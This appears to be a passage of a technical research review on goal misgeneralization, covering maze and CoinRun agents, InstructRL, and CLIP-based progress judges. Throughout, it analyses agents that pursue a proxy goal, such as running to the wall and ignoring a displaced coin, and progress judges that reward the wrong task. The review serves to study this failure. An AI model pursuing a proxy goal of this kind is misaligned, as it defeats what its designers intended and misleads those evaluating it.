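Brown and Young note that earlier work also found a shape bias in convolutional networks. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) found the reverse in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained three kinds of image classifier on simple images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Colour was by far the preferred cue in all three, with little variation over ten seeds. Their explanation is that simple rules correspond to many more settings of a network's weights than complicated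 ones do, so training is more likely to land on one. Colour is simple to detect because a single pixel is enough to identify it, whereas shape requires many (*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, 2018).

So convolutional networks don't generally prefer shape or colour. The way the images are drawn probably explains part of the disagreement between results. Brown and Young gave each maze cell 16×16 pixels, enough to make a cross look quite unlike a diamond. Colour channels might matter too. The walls in their mazes are black, so the floor must be lighter, and if it is white, red and blue crosses both appear dark in the green channel. An agent using that channel would seem to have learned shape when it couldn't tell the colours apart.

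### How an old goal survives new training

One of Brown and Young's two-stage agents, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds but had also come to value crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it learned to value the new one. For example, an agent that already pursued a red object of another shape gained much less preference for crosses from red-cross training than a previously untrained agent did.

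Their model of this process, which they call *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, *w*. A list of ones and zeros, φ, records which features an object has. The value of an object to the agent is

$$v=\phi\cdot S\,w$$

The *saliency matrix* *S* describes how readily each feature gains value, and how training on one feature affects others. The probability that the agent goes for the object, when the alternative is to reach nothing, is $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. Training on a goal φ<sub>g</sub> raises that goal's value until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ, at which point *w* has become

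$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot S\,w}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^{2}}\;S^{T}\phi_g$$

The top of the fraction is how much value the goal still lacks. The rest of the formula divides this shortfall among the goal's features. Geometrically, the update moves *w* the shortest distance to a point where the goal has the required value, which is why Brown and Young describe training as a series of projections.

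In a made-up example with two colours (red and blue) and two shapes (cross and diamond), *S* is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each colour and 2 for each shape. 1/τ is 5, and *w* starts at zero. For a red cross, $S^{T}\phi_g$ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, so its squared length is 1 + 4 = 5. The shortfall is also 5, so *w* becomes 1 for red and 2 for cross. Multiplying *w* by *S* gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 4. Because *S* enters twice, a feature that is twice as salient gets four times the value.

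| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |

After training on the red cross alone, the agent assigns a value of 4 to a blue cross and 1 to a red diamond. It would choose the blue cross about 95% of the time, although training never rewarded it for preferring shape to colour.

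In the last row, red already supplies 1 of the 5 units of value that the goal needs when training on the red diamond begins. Training has to add only 4, which it splits between red (0.8) and diamond (3.2). Diamond therefore ends up with less than the 4 it would have had without the earlier stage. Cross keeps its 4 because no maze in the second stage contains a cross. As a result, the agent values a red diamond at 5 and a red cross at 5.8. Offered both, it would choose the red cross, its old goal, about 69% of the time, even though it earned full reward on the new one.

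The entries of the actual matrix, fitted to all 298 agents, imply that crosses gain value roughly twice as fast as red or blue, but that diamonds gain it more slowly than either colour, which matches the behaviour of the agent trained on a red diamond. On the data used to fit it, the model correctly predicted the preferred outcome in 87.71% of clear cases. A version that used only the last training stage reached 77.28%, so earlier training matters. A version that used both stages without their order reached 87.10%, so order effects are small on average, though they do exist when goals share a feature.

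Each of these agents had only one seed. The broad patterns are fairly reliable because there were so many combinations of goals, but a striking preference in any one agent could be an accident like those Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

### What this suggests about pretrained encoders

All the maze agents above were convolutional networks trained from scratch, so we can only infer how pretrained agents would behave. Research on image classifiers and language models supports parts of that inference.

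The encoder therefore probably affects which feature the agent learns to use. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images where two features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape much more clearly than texture. Before training, a simple classifier could already read colour from the networks most easily, followed by shape and then texture. If the starting representation matters this much, replacing random weights with pretrained ones could change which feature the agent learns to use.

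Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, observed this kind of inheritance directly. They tested whether image classifiers trained on ImageNet matched an object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. Over 15 seeds, the classifiers matched by shape 63% of the time on average, up from 45% near the start of training. They then froze such classifiers and trained a second network on top to learn new labels from single examples. The second network took on the bias of the particular classifier beneath it and kept it throughout training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar effect in small networks, even when the underlying network had learned both features.

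Neither study involved an agent earning rewards. The closest match is *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), in which Cruz, Pona and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small pretrained language model, with PPO, the algorithm used for the maze agents. GPT-2 earned reward for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature, and negatively if it did not. In one task the target was a rating above 6 out of 10. An irrelevant feature, the word "review", always accompanied a high rating in training, so the reward was confounded as it was in the mazes.

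Before the reward training, Cruz and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could learn to detect each feature from GPT-2's internal representation. The easier the target was to detect compared with the irrelevant feature, the more reward GPT-2 earned on test prompts that separated the two. They then added training examples in which the irrelevant feature appeared alone. GPT-2 needed none of these examples to handle the test prompts correctly when the target was easiest to detect, but for harder targets they had to make up 1%, 5% or even 50% of the training data.

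This is decent evidence that a pretrained representation can determine which goal an agent learns when the reward fits more than one. However, the main results compare different features within the same small model, so they don't test the effect of changing the encoder. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which training failed.

Pretraining may not favour the feature the designers have in mind. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP and similar models on images of colour words printed in ink of another colour. The models overwhelmingly went by the word rather than the ink, a bias that the paper traces to how their representations encode the two. An encoder with this bias would make it harder to train an agent to follow the colour of a sign. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive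 Bias in Fine-Tuning*, find that whether a network reuses its pretrained features or learns new ones during fine-tuning depends partly on the relative size of the starting weights in different layers. Two agents could therefore share a pretrained encoder and still rely on different features.

The finding that old goals persist is harder to apply to pretrained encoders. Brown and Young kept the whole network between stages, including the layer that picks actions, so their results don't show whether the old preferences were stored in the encoder. An image-text encoder may favour some features over others without having an old goal. Old goals seem more likely to persist in a robot policy whose backbone has already learned to act on other tasks, because that training rewarded it for reaching particular things or gave it examples of doing so to copy.

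## A pretrained image-text encoder inside the policy

The most direct test of a pretrained agent on these three games came from a 2023 paper by Kim and colleagues, who used InstructRL as a baseline for their new method. InstructRL is a policy for following written instructions that three of them had helped develop the year before. It processes the game's images with M3AE, the pretrained image-text encoder mentioned earlier, and receives the goal in plain English. If a pretrained concept of a coin were enough to make an agent go for the coin, InstructRL should have done so.

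InstructRL did badly when the target moved, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it suffers from goal misgeneralization. They are probably right about CoinRun, but their scores are weaker evidence of a wrong goal than they seem, and they give almost no evidence about whether pretraining helped or hurt.

### Learning from recordings

InstructRL learns by imitation, so it needs an expert to copy. For each task, Kim and colleagues trained an expert with PPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, for 200 million steps on 500 training levels. They recorded 500 attempts by the CoinRun expert and 1,000 by the maze expert. An attempt lasts at most 500 steps, so the CoinRun recordings contain no more than 250,000 decisions.

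The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the recent images and an instruction. If $a^*_t$ is the expert's action at step *t*, $o_{\le t}$ the images so far and *x* the instruction, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid o_{\le t},x)$$

The loss is smallest when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions. In practice, the policy uses only four steps of history. Training runs through the recordings 50 times.

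Each task has one instruction. In CoinRun it is "The goal is to collect the coin." In the corner maze it is "Navigate a maze to collect the yellow cheese." In the colour-shape maze it is "Navigate a maze to collect the line," which leaves out the colour. Anyone who reads English would know from these instructions which goal the designers intended.

Kim and colleagues keep M3AE's weights frozen. They attach a small two-layer network to its output, blend that network's output with the original features, and train only the added layers and a two-layer transformer that chooses the actions. They found that this worked better than the alternatives for both InstructRL and their own method. M3AE therefore keeps whatever it had learned about coins from pictures and captions. They do not report whether its features pick out CoinRun's small cartoon coin, so a poor result could mean that the encoder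 never learned the relevant concept.

Kim and colleagues changed the games to produce 256×256-pixel images instead of the usual 64×64. In the largest mazes, a cell is then about ten pixels wide, which should keep the line from vanishing as it often did for Ramanauskas and Şimşek. Kim and colleagues also randomly rotated the CoinRun training images and changed their colours, but they did not alter the maze images. This matters in the colour-shape maze, where changing the colours might have broken the link between the line and the colour yellow, giving the policy a reason to rely on shape.

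A more serious problem with the recordings is that the CoinRun expert may itself have learned to run to the wall. If so, InstructRL could pass the displaced-coin test only by doing something that the expert it learned from would not have done.

### What the score counts

Kim and colleagues report *expert-normalized* scores, which compare the agent with an expert on the same kind of level:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{agent's success rate}}{\text{expert's success rate}}$$

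The training score is the agent's success rate over 100 runs in the training environment, divided by the success rate of the expert that made the recordings. The test score is the agent's success rate in the test environment, divided by that of a different expert trained there. This second expert has practised with coins in random places, so its success rate is roughly what a good player can achieve in the test environment. The scores are averages over three training runs.

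Success means reaching the intended target, and the score does not record where the agent went when it failed. The score also counts incidental pickups, which is the same weakness the raw coin counts have for agents trained from scratch.

The test also moves the coin and introduces new levels at the same time, with unfamiliar layouts and backgrounds. An imitator that has seen 500 recordings may well play worse on a new level even if the coin is in its usual place. A score on new levels with the coin still at the right-hand end would help separate this effect from goal misgeneralization. Kim and colleagues report no such score, although their released code has a setting for whether to evaluate on the levels used for the recordings.

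The paper does not report the experts' success rates, but a reader can infer some of them from the normalized scores, which are the agent's success rate divided by the expert's. If each run is scored on 100 levels, the agent's average success rate over three runs must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point. Nearly all the CoinRun test scores fit this pattern if the test expert succeeded on 99.5% of levels, and the training scores fit if the other expert succeeded on 96%. The normalized CoinRun scores would then be close to plain success rates. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and it seems to conflict with the paper's statement that testing covered 1,000 levels. If it is right, three runs give 300 test attempts, and a score near 60% has a sampling error of almost three percentage points, before counting differences between training runs.

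### The scores

Kim and colleagues show InstructRL's results on the three standard tests as bars in a chart, without exact values. They report that it did worse than both versions of their own method on all three, and they give enough of their method's scores to set an upper limit on InstructRL's. They also give InstructRL's exact scores on two variations of the tests.

| Test | InstructRL's test score |
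|---|---|
| Displaced coin | Below 63.3% |
| Corner maze | Below 36.1% |
| Colour-shape maze | Below 41.0% |
| Displaced blue gem, with a new instruction | 63.99% ± 3.07 |
| Maze with three objects, with a new instruction | 21.21% ± 1.52 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs. In training, InstructRL scored about the same as the frozen-CLIP version of the paper's method, which reached about 90% in CoinRun. InstructRL had therefore learned to play the ordinary game quite well, so general incompetence is unlikely to explain its trouble with displaced coins, though unfamiliar levels could account for some of that trouble.

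The maze results are harder to interpret. Even the best version of Kim and colleagues' method, which uses the same encoder to process the game's images, scored only 75% in training on the corner maze and 64% on the colour-shape maze. Many of the cases where agents like these miss the cheese in a new maze could therefore be capability failures. The chart does not separate agents that went to the corner from those that got lost, or agents that chose the yellow gem from those that reached neither object.

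A stripped-down version of Kim and colleagues' method gives a hint of how low InstructRL's CoinRun score could be. This version scored about 56% on the test, and improving the extra signal it received barely changed that score. That suggests the policy made little use of the signal, which would leave it with much the same resources as InstructRL. The random right-mover in *CoinRun* scored almost the same, 55.5%, but on a different version of the test, so the near-match may be a coincidence. Either way, a score in the fifties or low sixties is no sign that an agent is pursuing the coin.

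### What happened when the coin became a gem

One variation is close to being a better test of which goal InstructRL was pursuing. Kim and colleagues took agents trained on the coin, replaced the coin with a blue gem in a random place and changed the instruction to "The goal is to collect the blue gem." Neither the gem nor the sentence had appeared in InstructRL's training. InstructRL scored 63.99%, no worse than with displaced coins.

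If InstructRL had learned to seek yellow coins, removing the coin should have lowered its score. An agent that runs right and ignores the target would score about the same with a coin, a gem or nothing. Shah and colleagues' invisible-coin test relies on the same reasoning. The gem result is probably the best evidence in the study that InstructRL had learned the proxy.

Another possible explanation is that M3AE represents coins and gems similarly, so a policy that goes toward one also goes toward the other. The new instruction may also have had some effect. Running the same agents on gem levels with the old coin instruction would help separate these possibilities, but Kim and colleagues report no such run. The gem levels may also be easier, since the frozen-CLIP version of Kim and colleagues' own method scored about 14 points higher on gems than on coins. If they are easier for every agent,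 this could hide a real drop in InstructRL's performance.

The other variation tests agents from the colour-shape maze. It puts a yellow gem, a red diagonal line and a red straight line in the same maze, and the instruction asks for the red diagonal line. InstructRL scored 21.21% after normalization against an expert. The printed averages and standard deviations are consistent with the expert reaching the right object in only about 66% of mazes, which would put InstructRL's actual success rate at about 14%.

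An agent that always reached one of the three objects, chosen at random, would find the right one about a third of the time. InstructRL did much worse, so it was either drawn to the wrong objects, perhaps by a preference for yellow, or often failed to reach any. Poor navigation is plausible because even an expert trained on this task failed in a third of the mazes. A count of how often the agent reached each object would have distinguished these explanations.

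The training data for this test is also uncertain. According to the paper, the agents learned from the ordinary yellow-line recordings. The released code lists a different training environment, with a red line and a yellow gem. However, it also lists a single set of recordings for both maze tests, which agrees with the paper. If the agents had trained with both objects present, they would already have seen the choice that the colour-shape maze is meant to give them for the first time.

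### Inside the policy

Kim and colleagues also compared InstructRL's internal states in successful and failed attempts at CoinRun. They took the last ten steps of each attempt, on ten test levels with coins in different places. For a step *i* in one attempt, they found the step *j* in another attempt where the policy's internal state was most similar. They then found the step *k* in the first attempt that was most similar to *j*. If *k* is within one step of *i*, then *i* counts as *cycle-consistent*, which suggests that the policy represents the two attempts similarly.

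For InstructRL, 22.66% of steps were cycle-consistent between successes on different levels, and 35.09% between a success and a failure on the same level. Kim and colleagues think the first number should be high and the second low, because a good policy should treat reaching the coin as the same activity on every level and as different from missing it. They interpret InstructRL's results as the reverse of this pattern.

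As a baseline for these percentages, a *k* picked at random from the ten steps lands within one step of *i* 28% of the time. If every step in one attempt matched a single step in the other, the figure would be 20% or 30%. So 22.66% is about what one would expect from attempts that do not line up at all. The 35.09% is somewhat higher, but two attempts at the same level share the same scenery, so an encoder that represents scenery would make them look alike whatever the agent's goal. The analysis fits the idea that the coin has little influence on InstructRL's internal states, but it is not strong evidence for it.

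### Why the instruction made so little difference

A policy could run past the coin even though its input at every step included the instruction to collect it, because that instruction never changed. When the sentence is fixed, the policy is just a function of the image.

A single layer of a network shows how this works. Suppose the layer combines image features *v* with text features *c*, using weights $W_v$ and $W_c$ and a constant *b*:

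$$h=W_v v+W_c c+b$$

Since *c* is the same in every training example, $W_c c$ is a fixed list of numbers, and the layer could do exactly the same job without any text by using $b'=W_c c+b$ as its constant:

$$h=W_v v+b'$$

Training therefore doesn't push the network to connect the word "coin" with the coin in the picture. The displaced-coin test uses the same sentence, so *b′* doesn't change there either. This is the limiting case of the inequality from *APT* in the first section, with ε = 0.

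Kim and colleagues make the same point in the slides for their study, noting that the text features stay fixed within an episode and provide no different signal within a task. They add that policies of this kind usually learn from recordings of many different tasks. In a workshop version of the study, they also say that training agents to follow instructions often takes diverse demonstrations, which can be expensive to collect. InstructRL had no such variety here, so its results show the effect of adding one sentence to one task. They would be a poor guide to an agent that had learned from thousands of different commands.

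The argument leaves one way for pretraining to affect which goal the agent learns. M3AE learned from images and text together, so its features for an image might depend on the accompanying text. The sentence about the coin could then make the coin stand out in the features that reach the policy, even though the sentence never varies. But the policy would still have to learn to go to the coin rather than the wall, which is always beside it in training.

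The gem test is different because the sentence changes. In the simple layer above, a new sentence *c′* shifts the layer's output by $W_c(c'-c)$. The effect of that shift on the agent's behaviour was never tested in the recordings, so it could be sensible, harmful or negligible, though the gem score shows no sign of harm.

Training InstructRL without instructions would directly test whether the words matter. The released code supports this, but the paper includes no such results.

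### Showing the goal instead of describing it

Kim and colleagues also tested a version of InstructRL that replaces the text instruction with an image of the goal, which the agent receives at every step alongside its view of the game. They supplied goal images from the test environments too, so the agent had information about the displaced target that a sentence could not convey.

The argument about a constant sentence doesn't apply to a goal image, which varies from level to level. The version with goal images still did worse on all three tests than Kim and colleagues' frozen-CLIP method, which had none. Its displaced-coin score was therefore also below 63.3%.

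The training data probably explain this. In CoinRun, every goal image the agent saw in training came from a level with the coin at the right-hand end. The backgrounds varied, but following the picture and running right always led to the same place, so the variation did not determine which of the two goals the agent would learn. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the picture worked better than the sentence, or by how much.

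### The missing comparison

Kim and colleagues did not train a version of InstructRL with a randomly initialized encoder, so they cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. In one experiment labeled "scratch", the model trained from scratch is the one that scores the agent's progress in their own method, while the policy still uses pretrained M3AE to encode its observations of the game.

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 can't be used as the missing half of the comparison, because they differ in too many other ways.

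| | Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent | InstructRL |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Convolutional, from scratch | M3AE, pretrained and frozen |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| Experience | 200 million steps of its own | 500 recorded attempts |
| Levels | 100,000 | 500 |
| Input | One 64×64 image | Four 256×256 images |
| Instruction | None | One fixed sentence |

Any row of this table could explain any difference in how many displaced coins InstructRL and the older agent collected. The study therefore shows that a pretrained encoder does not reliably prevent poor results on these tests, but it cannot show whether an agent without one would have done worse.

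A partial substitute would take very little work. The experts that made the recordings are themselves agents trained from scratch on the same 500 levels, and Kim and colleagues have released them. Running the CoinRun expert on levels with displaced coins would show whether InstructRL's teacher goes for the coin or runs to the wall. If the expert runs to the wall and InstructRL goes for the coin, the difference must come from something other than the teacher's goal, and the pretrained encoder would be an obvious candidate. If both run to the wall, InstructRL may simply have copied the expert's behavior.

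The full comparison would not take much computing time either. Kim and colleagues report that training their own policy for CoinRun takes about four hours on two graphics cards, so ten runs with each encoder might take 80 hours on the same machine. Ten runs would be much better than three, because the goals of identically trained maze agents varied so much with the seed. Making the comparison fair would be harder. A large encoder starting from random weights might not learn to play at all from 500 recordings, and its low score would then reflect capability failure. Both agents would need enough data to do well on new levels with the coin in its usual place before their behaviour with displaced coins could reveal a difference in goals.

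### The case for language as a better specification

*Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a 2023 master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, makes a theoretical case for giving agents their goals in words. It attributes goal misgeneralization to *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies the real cause for the cause itself. The thesis argues that a reward compresses the description of a task so much that several different tasks can have the same reward, and that language should lose less information.

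The thesis expresses this with entropy, *H*, which measures how much information something carries on average. If *N* is the task the designers have in mind, $N_R$ its expression as a reward and $N_L$ its expression in natural language, then the thesis expects that for the same engineering effort

$$H(N_R)<H(N_L)\le H(N)$$

The first part is a plausible hypothesis, since writing "collect the coin, wherever it is" is much easier than devising a reward that rules out every other interpretation. The second part means only that a description cannot contain more information than the thing it describes.

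But the inequality concerns what the designers can express, whereas InstructRL's problem was what the policy had reason to learn. The policy received the same sentence throughout training, so the entropy of its instructions was zero. A rich language helps only if the agent already understands it or the training data give it a reason to learn. The thesis acknowledges that this involves many tasks, and treats the agent as able to pursue several goals depending on its instructions.

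Its definition of goal misgeneralization is useful here too. If $M_1$ measures success at the intended goal and $M_2$ success at another goal, a successfully trained agent misgeneralizes when, in the new setting,

$$\mathbb{E}[M_2]>\mathbb{E}[M_1]$$

$M_1$ is the share of CoinRun levels on which InstructRL gets the coin, and $M_2$ is the share on which it reaches the wall. Kim and colleagues report only $M_1$, so their results are not enough to check the inequality.

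The thesis does not supply the missing evidence on the three tests. Its repository lists foundation models (large pretrained models) among its topics, but the code is built around BabyAI, a simple grid world with written commands. The demonstration videos show agents carrying out "turn on the light bulb" and "go to the key", which are different tasks from finding a displaced coin or cheese.

### Other pretrained policies

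No other study appears to have tested a policy with a pretrained encoder on these three environments, including in 2025 and 2026, so some of the most obvious candidates seem to be untested. Testing an ImageNet or DINO encoder would show how visual concepts affect the learned goal without any language. Testing a policy built on a language model would show whether understanding the instruction much better makes up for the instruction never changing.

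*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model to give feedback on a maze agent, rather than as an encoder inside the policy. During training, the language model reviews the agent's behaviour and suggests situations where the agent might fail. The agent then acts in those situations, and a reward model learns from the language model's preferences. This feedback can supply exactly the information that the original reward lacked, so an improvement would not show that a pretrained encoder changes what an agent learns from a confounded reward.

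## A pretrained model as the judge of progress

InstructRL received the same instruction at every step, so the instruction could not indicate whether the agent was getting closer to the coin. In the same 2023 study, Kim and colleagues proposed the *Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy* (ARP), which uses CLIP to measure progress as the agent moves. CLIP compares each new game image with the instruction, and the policy receives the resulting number along with the image. M3AE still encodes the images for the policy.

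### How CLIP's score reaches the policy

CLIP turns the game image $o_t$ at step *t* and the instruction *x* into two lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the image fits the sentence better:

$$r_t=\frac{f_{\text{image}}(o_t)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(x)}{\lVert f_{\text{image}}(o_t)\rVert\,\lVert f_{\text{text}}(x)\rVert}$$

Kim and colleagues score every image in the expert's recordings this way. For each step, they add up the scores from that step to the end of the recording. The total is the *return*:

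$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i$$

The policy learns to predict the expert's next action from the last four steps of images, returns and actions. It also learns to predict the returns, which matters a lot.

During a test, the later images don't exist yet, so nobody can add up their scores. The researchers instead start with a target, set at the 90th percentile of the returns in the recordings, and subtract each score as it comes in:

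$$R_{t+1}=R_t-r_t$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recording lasts three steps and CLIP's scores are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30 as the expert nears the coin. The return at each step is the sum of the scores from that step onward, so the returns are 0.74, 0.54 and 0.30. In the test, the target return starts at 0.78 and the coin is on a ledge. One agent approaches the ledge, and another runs past it.

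| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Return 0.74, score 0.20 | Return 0.54, score 0.24 | Return 0.30 |
| Test: agent approaches the coin | Return 0.78, score 0.20 | Return 0.58, score 0.28 | Return 0.30 |
| Test: agent runs past the coin | Return 0.78, score 0.20 | Return 0.58, score 0.16 | Return 0.42 |

At the third step, the agent near the ledge receives 0.30, the same number that accompanied the expert's last move before taking the coin. The agent that ran past receives 0.42, because its last image matched the sentence poorly. The higher number indicates that something has gone wrong, but the recordings don't show how to correct it, because the coin was always at the end and the expert never had to turn back. The policy's response to 0.42 therefore depends on how its network happens to generalize.

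If the scores are all positive, a longer recording also has a higher return. Adding a slow first step with a score of 0.20 to the example would raise the starting return from 0.74 to 0.94, although the expert played no better. Asking for a high return therefore partly means asking for a long run. The policy can correct for this because it receives several recent returns, and the individual scores can be recovered from the differences between them.

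### Scores with three different judges

Kim and colleagues tested ARP with a frozen CLIP, with a fine-tuned CLIP, and with a smaller image-text model trained from scratch on the recordings. The policy's own image encoder was a pretrained M3AE in every case. The scores below are averaged over three runs and normalized against experts, as InstructRL's were.

| Test | Judge | Training score | Test score |
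|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced coin | Frozen CLIP | 89.58% | 63.32% ± 2.01 |
| | Fine-tuned CLIP | 90.28% | 72.36% ± 3.48 |
| | From scratch | 77.08% | 62.48% ± 5.32 |
| Corner maze | Fine-tuned CLIP | 75.47% | 36.13% ± 0.78 |
| | From scratch | 18.87% | 32.52% ± 2.71 |
| Colour-shape maze | Fine-tuned CLIP | 64.18% | 40.95% ± 2.97 |
| | From scratch | 22.51% | 37.62% ± 8.73 |

The frozen version's maze scores appear only as bars in a chart. They are lower than the fine-tuned version's and higher than InstructRL's.

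In CoinRun, the frozen CLIP did no better on the test than a judge with no pretraining. Pretraining helped only when combined with fine-tuning, which added nine points. Kim and colleagues conclude that pretraining is crucial to the quality of the signal, and the ten-point gap between the fine-tuned CLIP and the judge trained from scratch supports them. But the judge trained from scratch was also a smaller model, and its agent played worse even on training levels. Each agent's test score was about 80% of its training score. This comparison is rough because the two scores are measured against different experts, but it suggests that much of the benefit of pretraining may have been better play in general.

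The maze results are stranger. With the judge trained from scratch, the agent could hardly play the training version of the corner maze, yet it scored 32.52% on the test. The capable agent had four times the training score but scored only 3.6 points higher on the test. Distance probably explains some of this, since the cheese is always in the far corner in training, but in the test it is often close to the mouse's starting point, where even a poor navigator may stumble on it. In the colour-shape maze, the target's position is random in both versions, so something else must be raising the test score, perhaps a weaker test expert.

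An agent that barely works can still score in the thirties on the test. The fine-tuned version navigates well in training but misses the cheese in most test mazes, roughly as a corner-seeking agent would. Kim and colleagues say that ARP mitigates goal misgeneralization on all three tests. The CoinRun evidence for this is decent, but the corner maze result looks much more like a failure.

### When the policy ignores the judge

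The policy does not need CLIP's score on the training levels, because it can predict the expert's next move from the image alone. Although the score changes from step to step, it is redundant there in the same way as InstructRL's sentence.

Kim and colleagues found that the policy made little use of the return unless they added a second training task. Besides predicting the expert's action, the policy had to predict the return, with a penalty proportional to the squared error. Without that task, the displaced-coin score was 56.32% with the frozen CLIP and 56.28% with the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning the judge made almost no difference. With it, the scores rose to 63.32% and 72.36%. They changed little when the penalty's weight varied over a thousandfold range, staying between about 62% and 63% for the frozen version and between about 72% and 73% for the fine-tuned one.

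The 56% figure is a useful baseline because it comes from the same recordings, the same encoder and almost the same policy. If the CoinRun scores are close to plain success rates, the full method with a fine-tuned CLIP gets a little over a third of the coins that this baseline misses, and the version with a frozen CLIP gets about a sixth. The agent may get some of those extra coins because it survives more often on unfamiliar levels.

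As another check, the researchers replaced the instruction with a sentence about the venue of the 2023 NeurIPS conference and trained on the resulting scores. Performance fell significantly in both the training and the test environments. The fall in training shows that a meaningless signal harms the agent's play in general, so the test drop can't be attributed to goal choice. A more revealing experiment would train with the original instruction and change it only in the test, for instance to one about reaching the wall. An agent that follows the judge should then run past more coins.

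ARP's result in the analysis of the policy's internal states is best left out of the argument, although it appears to favour ARP strongly. With the fine-tuned CLIP, only 5.65% of steps matched between a success and a failure on the same level, compared with 35.09% for InstructRL. The method as described can't produce a number as low as 5.65%. The two most similar steps from a pair of attempts are always each other's nearest match, so at least one step in ten must match. Perhaps some levels had no failures to compare and entered the average as zeros.

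### Fine-tuning on the same ambiguous recordings

CLIP learned from captioned pictures that look little like CoinRun, so its scores for game images can be unreliable. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, saw a similar problem when they used CLIP's score as the reward for a simulated car climbing a hill. The score peaked in the right place, but it rose much more clearly toward that peak when the scene had realistic textures.

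Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the expert's recordings by adding small layers to its image and text halves and leaving the original weights alone. They used two losses. One, adapted from a method called VIP, treats each recording as a countdown to the goal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[r(o_1,x)]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(r(o_t,x)+1-\gamma\,r(o_{t+1},x)\big)\big]$$

The first term lowers the scores of opening images. The second pushes each score towards γ times the next score, minus 1. With γ = 1 and a final score of 0, an image ten steps before the end would score −10. The scores are cosines, which can't go below −1, so after fine-tuning they follow this pattern only loosely, but they should still climb steadily through a recording.

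The other loss trains a small added network to predict which action the expert took between two consecutive images, using CLIP's features for those images. This encourages CLIP features that leave out backgrounds and other details unrelated to the agent.

Neither loss separates the coin from the wall, because every training recording ends at both and a countdown to one is as accurate as a countdown to the other. The model may not need the coin at all to reduce the action loss, since the character's movement usually shows which button the expert pressed. Fine-tuning could therefore have turned a mediocre coin detector into an excellent wall detector. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that learning progress from the order of images assumes that achievement advances with time, which holds for successful demonstrations. This assumption fails when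 an agent runs away from a displaced coin.

In practice, fine-tuning helped in CoinRun. Each loss raised the test score by itself, while the training score stayed at about 90%.

| Losses used to fine-tune CLIP | Displaced-coin score |
|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 63.32% ± 2.01 |
| Action loss | 67.34% ± 2.66 |
| Countdown loss | 70.35% ± 1.01 |
| Both | 72.36% ± 3.48 |

One explanation is that CLIP's pretraining favored the coin over the wall. The fine-tuned features blend CLIP's original features with the output of the new layers, and the instruction mentions a coin but not a wall. If CLIP already connects the coin with that word, strengthening that connection may be the easiest way to make the score climb. This would fit the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, where the model tended to learn whichever feature its representation made easier to detect. Another possibility is that fine-tuning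 merely made the signal smoother and easier for the policy to use. The researchers' plots show the fine-tuned score climbing more steeply as the agent approaches its target. A plot of the score as an agent runs past a displaced coin would help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers don't describe one.

More recent work on robots shows that pretrained models can report progress on a task the robot isn't doing. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, made 500 simulated videos of a robot arm moving one of two objects. They paired each video with the correct instruction and with one that named the other object, then used several models to estimate progress. Under the correct instruction, estimates from Robometer, a model trained to score robot behaviour, rose almost perfectly with time, with a rank correlation of 0.983. Under the wrong instruction, they still rose for 76% of the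 video's duration. For R²VLM, another specialized model, the average peak estimate for the wrong task was higher than the estimate for the correct task at completion.

General-purpose models not fine-tuned on demonstrations showed a wider gap between right and wrong instructions, at least 0.69 compared with at most 0.37 for the four specialized models. But two of the general-purpose models also gave rising progress scores on the wrong object more than 60% of the time. Hu and colleagues' own system performed best. It uses a general-purpose model to list the events in a video and then check them against the images. Training a judge on demonstrations can therefore leave it measuring the passage of time, though this comparison doesn't isolate fine-tuning as the cause because the models also differ in size and design.

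Fine-tuning also mattered in a robot-arm test that Kim and colleagues ran alongside the games. The arm learned to pick up a cup from 100 demonstrations covering 80% of the table, and was then tested with the cup in the remaining 20%. A frozen CLIP gave about the same result as a baseline without language, while fine-tuning raised the success rate from 20.37% to 50.93%. This test has no obvious proxy goal, so it mostly measures whether the arm can reach new places.

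### New targets and goal images

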